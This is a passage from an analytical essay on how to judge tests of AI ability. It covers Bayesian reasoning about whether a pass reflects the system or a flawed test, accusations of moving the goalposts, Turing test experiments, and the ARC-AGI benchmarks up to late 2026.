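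Mayo also objects that a surprising result alone rarely gives us positive grounds for blaming a particular assumption. In Dorling's example, the probability of the assumption about the Earth's rotation falls to 0.003, although the discrepancy is the only new evidence against it. Mayo would reject a theory only after a severe test had ruled out errors in the assumptions, and an assumption only after a severe test had shown it was false. Until then, she would say that the evidence doesn't show where the error lies.

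She is right that a drop from 0.8 to 0.28 is no substitute for finding a fault. A sceptic who calls the test flawed on the basis of this calculation alone is mostly repeating their original opinion of the machine. But the calculation does show how useful a proper study of the test would be. The sceptic's probability for the ability would rise from 0.093 to 0.27 if the study established that the test is valid, and fall to 0.026, close to its original value, if it established that the test is invalid. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), which defends a non-Bayesian approach in the tradition of Karl Popper, similarly argues that scientists can test their background assumptions and use the results to guide their work.

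We can also measure some of the likelihoods instead of guessing them. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of an archaeologist who checks a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. Testers can give a test to people known to have the ability and to simple programs that nobody thinks have it. If a program that sees only the answer options passes a reading test, the test is easy to pass without reading.

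However, simple programs may be a poor guide to how a powerful system without the ability would do, and we have no powerful system known to lack it. Testers may therefore compare a new test with an older one that is also in doubt. Bovens and Hartmann show that agreement between two doubtful instruments can lower our confidence if the result they agree on is improbable. If a very weak system does well on two such tests of reasoning, we should suspect both tests.

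The likelihoods are much easier to judge fairly before the result than after it. To use the theorem properly after a pass, we have to work out how likely we would have thought a pass was if we hadn't known about it, which Mayo considers very hard to imagine. We are also tempted to change the figures. If the sceptic decides after seeing the pass that a system without the ability would pass even a valid test half the time, instead of 5% of the time, the pass raises C only from 0.02 to 0.03.

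Someone who chose that figure in advance would have to accept that failing such an easy test is weaker evidence about the system. A failure would move the undecided person from 0.5 to 0.18, instead of 0.11. Under the original figures, the sceptic would also have to trust the test more if the machine failed, with V rising from 0.8 to 0.93. Changing the figures only after an unwelcome pass is one way to reject a test ad hoc.

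### If the ability comes in degrees

The illustration assumes that a system either has the ability or lacks it. This may suit a narrow skill, but it suits reasoning and general intelligence badly. It can also make a test look worse than it is, because a sceptic who finds it almost incredible that the system has the ability must attribute a pass mostly to flaws in the test.

Suppose instead that the sceptic allows for partial ability, giving full ability a probability of 0.02 as before, partial ability 0.28 and no ability 0.70. A system with partial ability passes a valid test half the time and an invalid one 80% of the time, and the other figures stay the same. After a pass, the probability of full ability rises to 0.06 and that of partial ability to 0.52, while that of no ability falls to 0.42. The probability that the test is valid falls only to 0.51, compared with 0.28 when the sceptic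 didn't allow for partial ability.

The sceptic now thinks that the machine probably has at least some of the ability, and no longer has much reason to reject the test. To learn more, they need results on harder or more varied items that a system with partial ability would usually fail. The two-way version left out this conclusion, which is often the most sensible one.

Validity comes in degrees too, and it depends on the conclusion we draw from the score, so we have to state that conclusion before assigning a probability to V.

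### If beliefs about the machine and the test are connected

Treating C and V as independent is also a simplification. Someone who thinks language models only imitate reasoning may, for the same reason, think they can easily pass text-based tests without reasoning. In the illustration, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test is to be valid *if the system lacks the ability*. If the sceptic puts that probability at 0.5 instead of 0.8, a pass raises the probability of C only from 0.02 to 0.047.

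Bovens and Hartmann criticise other Bayesians for usually treating theories and background assumptions as independent, since Duhem's problem arises partly because the two are so closely connected. They show that a connection can help an improbable hypothesis. In one case, a positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.16 if the instrument's reliability is independent of the hypothesis, but to 0.20 if the instrument is more likely to be reliable when the hypothesis is true. We therefore can't assume that a connection between belief in the machine and belief in the test favours the sceptic.

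Even if C and V start out independent, a pass connects them. After one pass, the undecided person knows that if the machine lacks the ability, the test is probably invalid, and a second pass on the same test would then not be very surprising. Two passes should therefore raise their probability for C to 0.89. If they forget the connection and treat their new probabilities for C and V, 0.83 and 0.70, as independent, they will get 0.95. People who update after each announcement can easily become too confident if they forget that several of the results came from the same test.

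### If the score says more than "pass"

A pass or a failure only summarizes what happened, and the details can support the opposite conclusion. Dorling imagines an experiment on extrasensory perception in which a subject correctly guesses every one of a thousand cards. Believers say the power works fully only under ideal conditions, so even they should expect some errors. Cheating explains a perfect score much better, so the result should weaken our belief in the power. Similarly, if even the best human experts make mistakes on a test, a machine's perfect score may be better evidence that it had seen the answers than that it has the ability.

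A near miss can also be good evidence for an ability. An experiment by Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas gave a result that was wrong by a factor of two, but physicists still took it as support for the theory that tiny electric currents cause magnetism, because no rival theory predicted anything close to it. If people average 80% on a test and systems without the ability score about 10%, a machine that scores 75% has not passed, but its score is much easier to explain if it has most of the ability than if it has none.

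## When rejecting a passed test is moving the goalposts

Critics who reject a test only after a machine has passed it are often accused of moving the goalposts. Sometimes the accusation is fair. But a pass can also expose a real fault in the test, and a critic who has noticed the fault may sound just like one who is making excuses.

### The charge, and the evidence that people shift

The historian Pamela McCorduck described a recurring pattern in AI research, known as the AI effect: once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works. A friend of a Scientific American writer sees the same pattern today. He thinks most people in 1995 would have called current systems humanlike in intelligence, or even superhuman.

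Part of the pattern is only a change in what people call "AI". Speech recognition was once a central problem of the field, and people stopped calling it AI when it became an everyday product. They could do that without changing their minds about what intelligence requires. The charge of moving the goalposts also often treats different people as one. If some people thought chess proved intelligence and others dismissed Deep Blue, nobody changed their standard. To show that a particular critic moved the goalposts, we need to know what that critic accepted before. Forrester's accusation against Marcus at least cites an earlier standard, a definition that Marcus had helped to write.

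*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes an experiment by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin on whether reading about AI shifts what people consider essential to being human. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that they thought AI shared, such as using logic and language, and ten that they thought were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and holding beliefs. In a survey, 200 people broadly agreed, rating humans as more capable on all 20 but by much more on the distinctive ones. Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees and rate how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings.

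The full series had five studies and 5,111 participants. In the later studies, Santoro and Monin tested whether thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would have the same effect, and whether participants were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also found that just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. The effect was repeated in several studies, though the same team ran them all. They collected the data before ChatGPT appeared, and in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

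These results only partly support the charge of moving the goalposts. Santoro and Monin expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but people did not. Someone who decides that humour matters more and logic matters as much as before hasn't denied that a machine can reason. The participants were also rating what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent. Their response is closer to Leakey's option of redefining "man" than to rejecting a test of reasoning.

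Exposure to AI can also change people's views in the machine's favour. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that people considered attributes of mind less unique to humans after encountering language models. The two findings are compatible because an attribute can be essential to humans without being unique to them.

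### False summits

The essay *Summits and Goalposts* argues that tests of AI can mislead us as a mountain can mislead climbers, who sometimes reach what looked like the top and find that there is more to climb. They haven't changed their destination, but they could not see it properly from below.

In the essay's best example, a student who had made friends through text alone was discussing AI companions in a seminar. The student realised that these friends had always assumed they would meet if one travelled near the other. Nobody had needed to say so, because every online friend had been a person. Similarly, nobody who proposed conversation as a test of intelligence needed to add that the speaker should remember the conversation the next day.

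This is a reasonable answer to the argument about 1995, because people shown a modern chatbot then would have judged it by its strengths before they had time to discover its weaknesses. But any critic can claim that a newly noticed condition was there all along, so the defence needs some limit.

Two people can disagree about whether the same AI system has reached a real milestone. In June 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether ever larger versions of GPT-3 would eventually do all human intellectual work. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls a related email discussion in which Pinker, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

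Aaronson also admitted, in a comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had associated the inventor Ray Kurzweil with the idea that human-level AI would emerge once computers were fast enough, and had thought it one of the stupidest theses he had ever heard. He believed someone would still have to work out what to do with the computing power, and that this might take centuries.

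Neither side was moving the goalposts merely by emphasising one kind of evidence. A blunder is good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the critic can explain why anyone with that ability would avoid it. But the critic then has to give the next model some credit for avoiding it. A critic who responds to each corrected blunder by citing a new one, and never raises their estimate of the machine, is counting only the failures as evidence.

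### Lakatos and the hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a famous example of protecting a claim by redefining a word. In *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One student describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student defends the formula by declaring that a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid, so the hollow cube counts as two polyhedra. He keeps narrowing the definition as the class raises more counterexamples. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It protects the formula, but the class learns little about where the formula holds.

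It learns more by examining the proof. One step removes a face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which works for an ordinary cube but not for the hollow one, whose inner surface stays closed. Restricting the formula to solids that allow this step also excludes the hollow cube, but for a reason that anyone can check on new solids.

Suppose a machine passes a reasoning test, and a critic answers that only living things do "real" reasoning. This is monster-barring, because it narrows the definition of reasoning to exclude the machine. A critic who shows that the machine relied on a wording cue also rejects the test, but identifies why passing it didn't demonstrate reasoning. Rejecting a test after a pass is ad hoc when the only reason for doing so is the wish to avoid the conclusion.

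In his later work on science, Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its changes only absorb evidence against it. *Summits and Goalposts* considers the ARC-AGI tests progressive because their creator, François Chollet, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each new version has tested something specific, such as exploration and planning in ARC-AGI-3.

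This is a good reason not to accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts every time he releases a harder test. But designers can choose tasks that current systems fail, so low scores at a test's release don't confirm much. When the essay appeared, leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and within months GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency. Predicting results on tasks or systems that the designer had not yet tried would be more impressive.

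### Four questions about an objection

*Did the critic object before the machine passed?* If so, the critic can't have invented the objection to escape the result. The objection is especially credible if the critic also refused to count earlier failures on the test as evidence against machines, since a worthless test provides no evidence whether machines pass or fail. The question is harder to apply when nobody could have noticed the fault sooner. People noticed the flaw in the faux pas stories only because a weak model did suspiciously well on them, but the objection was still sound.

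A critic who blames a pass on a fault in the test needs evidence of that fault apart from the pass itself. Without any, the critic is only repeating the opinion they started with. Even a real fault may be too small to explain the result, as the flawed items in the Winograd schema challenge were.

One way to check an objection to a passed test is to ask whether the critic would accept what it implies about people. Some people dismiss AI as mimicry and pattern matching, but as Simmons notes, humans also learn by imitation. If imitation ruled out intelligence, humans would not be intelligent either. Critics are sometimes right to treat people and machines differently, as with the robot programmed to pass the mirror test, but they have to show that the difference they rely on exists.

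*Does the objection predict where the system will fail?* Someone who suspects a shortcut can usually describe a changed item that would defeat it, as Ullman did with his transparent bag, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. This question is harder to apply to Block's look-up machine, which would reply sensibly to anything a judge typed. An objection based on the machine predicts no failures, so further test results could neither support nor weaken it, but it could still be correct about what intelligence is.

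An objection to a test may be true or false whether critics raise it before or after a machine passes the test. We should therefore give more weight to the evidence and the predictions than to the timing, which mostly helps us guess the critics' motives.

### Applying the questions to the Turing test

Turing proposed his game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague. *Understanding Is a Process* notes that the proposal presupposes that taking part in a natural conversation is evidence of intelligence. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes.

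Turing answered several objections in the same 1950 paper. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said the year before that a machine wouldn't equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, and in effect asked whether Jefferson would accept that conclusion. Others said that a machine could never be kind or enjoy strawberries and cream, and Turing answered that they were generalising from the limited machines they had seen. Ada Lovelace had written that a computing machine can't originate anything, and Turing replied that machines often surprised him.

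Turing accepted that a thinking machine might lose the imitation game because it thought too differently from a person. He therefore treated a pass as evidence of thinking, but not a failure as evidence against it. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence*, written before GPT-4.5's pass, takes the same position. Anyone who held that position before the pass and rejects the test now needs a reason for the change.

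*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the 2025 pass. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 online participants, each of whom played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. In the persona prompt, they told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For a replication with 205 online participants, they made every game last 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired, with GPT-5. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

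| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

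The experimenters had registered in advance, among other hypotheses, that judges would do no better than chance against the models being evaluated. That standard is stricter than Turing's forecast. GPT-4.5 meets Turing's forecast even without the persona prompt, because judges in the two groups combined identified the human in only about 64% of its games.

Rahimov and colleagues asked for longer conversations and better incentives, and a reader commenting on *Large language models pass the Turing test* would not say a system had passed until it met further conditions. Turing suggested five minutes, so a critic who used to accept his version would be raising the standard. But the objection implies that judges will do better with more time, and the 15-minute games tested this. Llama's win rate among online participants was nine points lower than in the short games, a difference that chance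 could easily explain, and it still passed. Jones and Bergen agree that games lasting hours, expert judges and bonuses would be worth trying. Anyone who thinks 15 minutes is too short should now say how long would be enough.

Another complaint is that GPT-4.5 can't have passed a test of indistinguishability, because judges chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If we accepted the complaint, an unusually engaging person who kept beating other people at the game would fail the test too.

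The objection that the test rewards seeming human more than being intelligent does much better on the four questions. Jones and Bergen had already written in 2023 that intelligence, narrowly conceived, isn't enough to pass, so Bergen didn't invent this interpretation to explain away GPT-4.5's result. They also have evidence for it besides GPT-4.5's pass. Judges made small talk in 61% of games but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. If the objection is right, a capable model will often lose when nobody tells it how to seem human, as GPT-4.5 did with the students. It's also easy to accept that the people who lost to GPT-4.5 were no less intelligent for it, as the objection implies.

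However, most of this shows that an intelligent system can fail the test, without showing that an unintelligent one can pass it. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But judges who go mainly by style could prefer the machine for that reason. It is reasonable to doubt that the test measures general intelligence, but there is little basis for denying that these models can pass for a person in a short chat.

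Jefferson's objection gets nearly the opposite result. He made it long before any pass, but it predicts no failure that a judge could observe, and few people would apply it consistently to one another. Its age alone is also weak support, because a critic of this test can find a precedent for almost any objection. Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about the test.

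It is harder to tell whether Melanie Mitchell moved the goalposts when she compared fluent language with chess in her 2024 essay for *Science*. She also told Communications of the ACM that people had taken the idea of the Turing test "too literally". She wrote the essay before GPT-4.5's result but after ChatGPT had made machine fluency familiar, so its timing only partly supports her. Her argument from the history of chess doesn't depend on the Turing test, but it is an analogy, and ELIZA's level score with GPT-4o is more direct evidence about the test.

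*Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) observes that reports of programs passing the Turing test have had relatively little effect. The AI effect could explain this, but it could also be that few researchers ever considered the test decisive. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in *Science* that proposes to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. Other questions may be more useful, but switching to them does not show that AI can't do these things.

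### Moving the goalposts towards the machine

People can also loosen a standard until a system meets it. The Turing test provides a mild example. In 2023, Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4 fell short of people in the two-party game, scoring 49.7% to their 66%. In their 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4 scored 54% and people 67%, which counted as a pass. GPT-4 had improved by about four points and was still well behind people, so the verdict changed mainly because the standard did. The new standard, doing as well as chance, is defensible, and the 2024 experiment was preregistered. But a reader who saw only the two verdicts would think GPT-4 had improved much more than it had. The three-party game avoids this problem because 50% is both chance and the human baseline.

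There is similar pressure to loosen the definition of "superintelligence". In the discussion of *Moving Goalposts*, a software developer resists applying the word to current models, saying that Claude Opus 4.5 can do perhaps half of the developer's job and none of the rest. The developer thinks the word should mean something like AI replacing human labour wholesale, and adds that the model could barely run a vending machine. Another commenter replies that this problem has since been partly fixed, so people who resist a looser definition also have to keep their examples up to date.

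We can ask the same four questions of anyone who says that AGI has arrived. The first two are whether they held their definition before systems met it, and whether they have a reason for it other than that systems now meet it. Chen and his co-authors have such a reason, since they argue that no individual person meets the stricter definitions. The third is whether they apply the definition consistently, as Agüera y Arcas does when he counts even the first large language models as AGI. The fourth is whether their claim predicts success at anything nobody has tried yet. Huang gave no definition in his announcement, so he predicted nothing in particular.

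A looser definition can be consistent and still mislead. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who thinks "AGI" was a helpful term when the contrast was with programs that only filtered spam or detected fraud. Today's best systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall far short of others. If a company calls its model AGI because it handles a broad range of tasks, customers may conclude that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is what the term means in OpenAI's charter. The company would need separate evidence for that claim.

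## What happened to criteria that were set in advance

People set an advance criterion when they state, before a result is known, which results will count as evidence for which conclusions. This makes it easier to detect if they change the standard after a system meets it, because anyone can compare what they said before with what they say afterwards. Researchers, forecasters and companies have set several such criteria for AI, and by late 2026 systems had met some of them. We can ask whether each criterion was clear, whether it was still a good one when the results came in, and whether the people who set it kept to it.

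### Chollet's definition and the first two ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He objected to measuring skill alone because a developer can give a machine almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. His definition therefore accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how different those tasks are from anything it has seen before. A player who reaches a given standard at a new game after ten rounds counts as more intelligent than one with the same background knowledge who needs ten million.

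Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only what most children know by the age of four, such as that objects hold together, and each has a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, though two people are a very small human baseline.

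Chollet claimed in 2019 that the test could measure a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He said that if a system solved the tasks at human level, people could program an AI with just a few examples to do a wide range of tasks that normally require such intelligence. But he admitted that nobody had yet established the test's validity, so this conclusion was a conjecture.

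For five years this hardly mattered, because language models did badly. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that each task cost about $26 with less computing and $4,560 with more, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI", and that ARC Prize had said so dozens of times that year.

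The test's scoring also counted only correct answers and left out efficiency, which is essential to Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

A much smaller system provides further evidence that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The company trained it only on ARC data, including the examples from the evaluation tasks but not their answers. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, not far below the 82.8% that o3 had scored on them in its cheaper setting. The true figure may be somewhat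 lower, because the company reported its own results and developers can study public tasks while they design a system. Even so, a program that can only solve grid puzzles came close to o3's score. On ARC-AGI-2, the next version, it scored only about 17%.

*PotARCin* (2026) raises the related question of whether a system that scores high on ARC-AGI-1 has learned the rules behind its correct grids as skills it can reuse in closely related tasks, as a person who understood the rules normally could.

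In his post about o3, Chollet proposed a broader criterion, that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Releasing a new test after AI passes the last one applies this criterion rather than changing it, because the criterion is whether people can still create such tasks. A single such task shows that AGI has not arrived. But the criterion sets no limit on how long or how hard designers have to search before they conclude that none exists, so someone could postpone that conclusion indefinitely.

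ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People need about 300 seconds for a task, up from 30 on the earlier version, and at least two members of the public solved each task. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. By November 2026, the top score from a commercial model was 95.8%.

Chollet and colleagues think that models became good at both tests partly by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Keeping the test tasks private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on very similar tasks. As evidence of such training, Chollet and colleagues cite the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had mentioned ARC or the code. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but they say they don't know how much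 it helped.

In an interview quoted by funkervogt in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet calls training on generated puzzles "preemptive brute forcing" and predicts that developers will do it with ARC-AGI-3 too, though at greater expense. He said this before any system had passed, so he can't have invented it to explain a pass away. But if he thought practice alone could beat the new test, he already had reason to treat a pass as weaker evidence of general learning.

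### What a pass on ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to show

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, chooses a move and sees what changes. Later levels of each game are harder and combine ideas from earlier ones.

The scoring finally measured a kind of efficiency. If a typical successful player completes a level in h moves and the system takes a moves, the system's score for the level is

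(h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says a system beats the test when its efficiency on its first encounter with the private games, averaged over all of them, matches or exceeds that of humans.

The human baseline leaves out people who got stuck, because h is the median number of moves among the players who completed each level. ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, paying each at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they completed. Many got stuck even on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. In the replays that ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists for those games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people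 who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means at least two people solved each game, while the 0.26% is one system's average over many games. An ordinary person who played every game would score well below 100%, so a system that reaches 100% has done considerably better than one.

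In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline, h, from the number of moves made by the second-best player on each level to the median number. One reason was that a lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody could match by reasoning. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient result on one level could make up for a weak result on another. It estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, but no leading model scored more than 1% at the time. The effect on a system near the human level could be much larger. If the second-best player needed 14 moves and the median player 20, a system that took 17 would have scored 68% under the old rule and more than 100% under the new one. No system was close to passing when the rule changed, so the change can't have been made to turn a particular failure into a pass.

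It was clearer how to score a pass on ARC-AGI-3 than what a pass would mean. ARC Prize's preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, said that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" when an artificial system matches people's learning efficiency, which a reader could easily have taken to mean that beating the test would establish AGI. But Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the test would not mean we had AGI. He thought that as long as nobody had solved it, we could be very confident that we didn't.

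### Astra's two scores

When GPT-6 Astra took the test in September 2026, ARC Prize reported two results. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher figure.

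The technical paper had not settled which of these would count. It said that official scores would use no harness, because AGI shouldn't need help designed for particular tasks. ARC Prize had good evidence for this rule. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games, but in another game it still scored 0% with the same harness. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses features that OpenAI designed for general use. The paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would be built into developers' own products.

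The Provider Adapter is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago without having to write it down. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Combined with Donkers's one-way criterion, that belief implies that Astra's 62.7% counts against its being AGI, whatever it scored elsewhere. Someone who thinks the adapter just gives Astra an ordinary memory will reject that inference.

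Before launch, ARC Prize also predicted that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI. It expected that even an AI that solved a game would probably need far more exploration than a person. This prediction failed in the Provider Adapter, where Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks that leading systems tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. It reported its mistake plainly, which is a good sign that the prediction was serious.

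Astra was efficient only in its use of moves. Its best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The technical paper acknowledges that time and computing are resources too, and says that the test deliberately counts only moves. The test doesn't measure earlier practice either, though Chollet's definition includes it. A model trained on thousands of similar games could need few moves on a new one without being a quick learner in general.

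Other companies' models soon caught up. The best scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the early results come from the organisation's technical paper on ARC-AGI-3:

| Test | Early result | Best model by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, winner of the 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, winner of the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5%, best model at release | 100% |

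The 100% score is from OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which the page dates to 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. ARC-AGI-3 therefore no longer separates the leading models, less than eight months after its release, though it still separates them from smaller ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so the ability to solve the grids in the first two tests is clearly not enough for the games in the third.

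ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It said it had made clear at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The launch announcement does not include this caveat, but Donkers's remark and the 2024 post about o3 show that the caveat predates Astra's result. ARC Prize therefore kept to its criterion, though the preview page had encouraged people to think a pass would mean more.

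ARC Prize's next step may be harder to defend. The organization is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. These may be the most important abilities to measure now, but few ordinary people have them. A system that failed such a test might still be able to do everything an ordinary person finds easy, so the failure would not rule out AGI under Chollet's 2024 criterion.

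### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them. Seven are demanding but fairly ordinary kinds of work:

- follow a new film and explain its plot
- do the same for a new novel
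- write short biographies without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.

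Success is much easier to judge on some of these tasks than on others. Anyone can look up whether the cases in a legal brief exist, but judges may well disagree about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer. This matters because the threshold is eight, so a system that did all seven ordinary tasks would still need one of the other three.

Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is fair if the list is treated as a definition of AGI, since hardly anyone wins any of these prizes. Most people couldn't do all seven of the ordinary tasks either, which include drafting legal briefs and writing large programs. The charge that Marcus moved from an easier definition to a harder list needs qualifying, because he published the bet about ten months before the definition, which he wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues. A fairer complaint is that he now has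 two standards and can cite whichever one the latest system fails.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence about the video game task, but learning small turn-based games is a much smaller achievement than learning almost any game. The bet runs until the end of 2027, so we don't yet know whether both sides will accept the outcome.

### Metaculus's conditions for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, a forecasting website, opened a question in 2020 about when someone would publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To count, a single system has to meet four conditions:

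- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, which a contest for chatbots offered
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schema challenge
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

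The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game. This rules out bundling four separate programs.

The conditions look precise, and in 2020 they were a reasonable way to require several different abilities at once, but they have since become less useful. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so someone has to decide which other Turing test is close enough. The Winograd challenge lost much of its value when language models passed it and its designers concluded that it was a poor test of common sense.

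The limit on SAT exams causes a different problem. It was meant to prevent contamination, but developers now train models on much of the public internet, which contains many old exams. A leading model could be far better at mathematics than the condition requires and still fail it because its training data included too many old exams. The game condition has the same problem, since players have posted complete guides to the game online.

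Someone who follows the wording strictly might therefore have to say that no weakly general AI exists long after systems have all the abilities the question was about. Waiving the limit on exams would be consistent with the question's purpose, but it would mean changing a condition after seeing the results. The question gave exact scores but no guidance on which conditions mattered most.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

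In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

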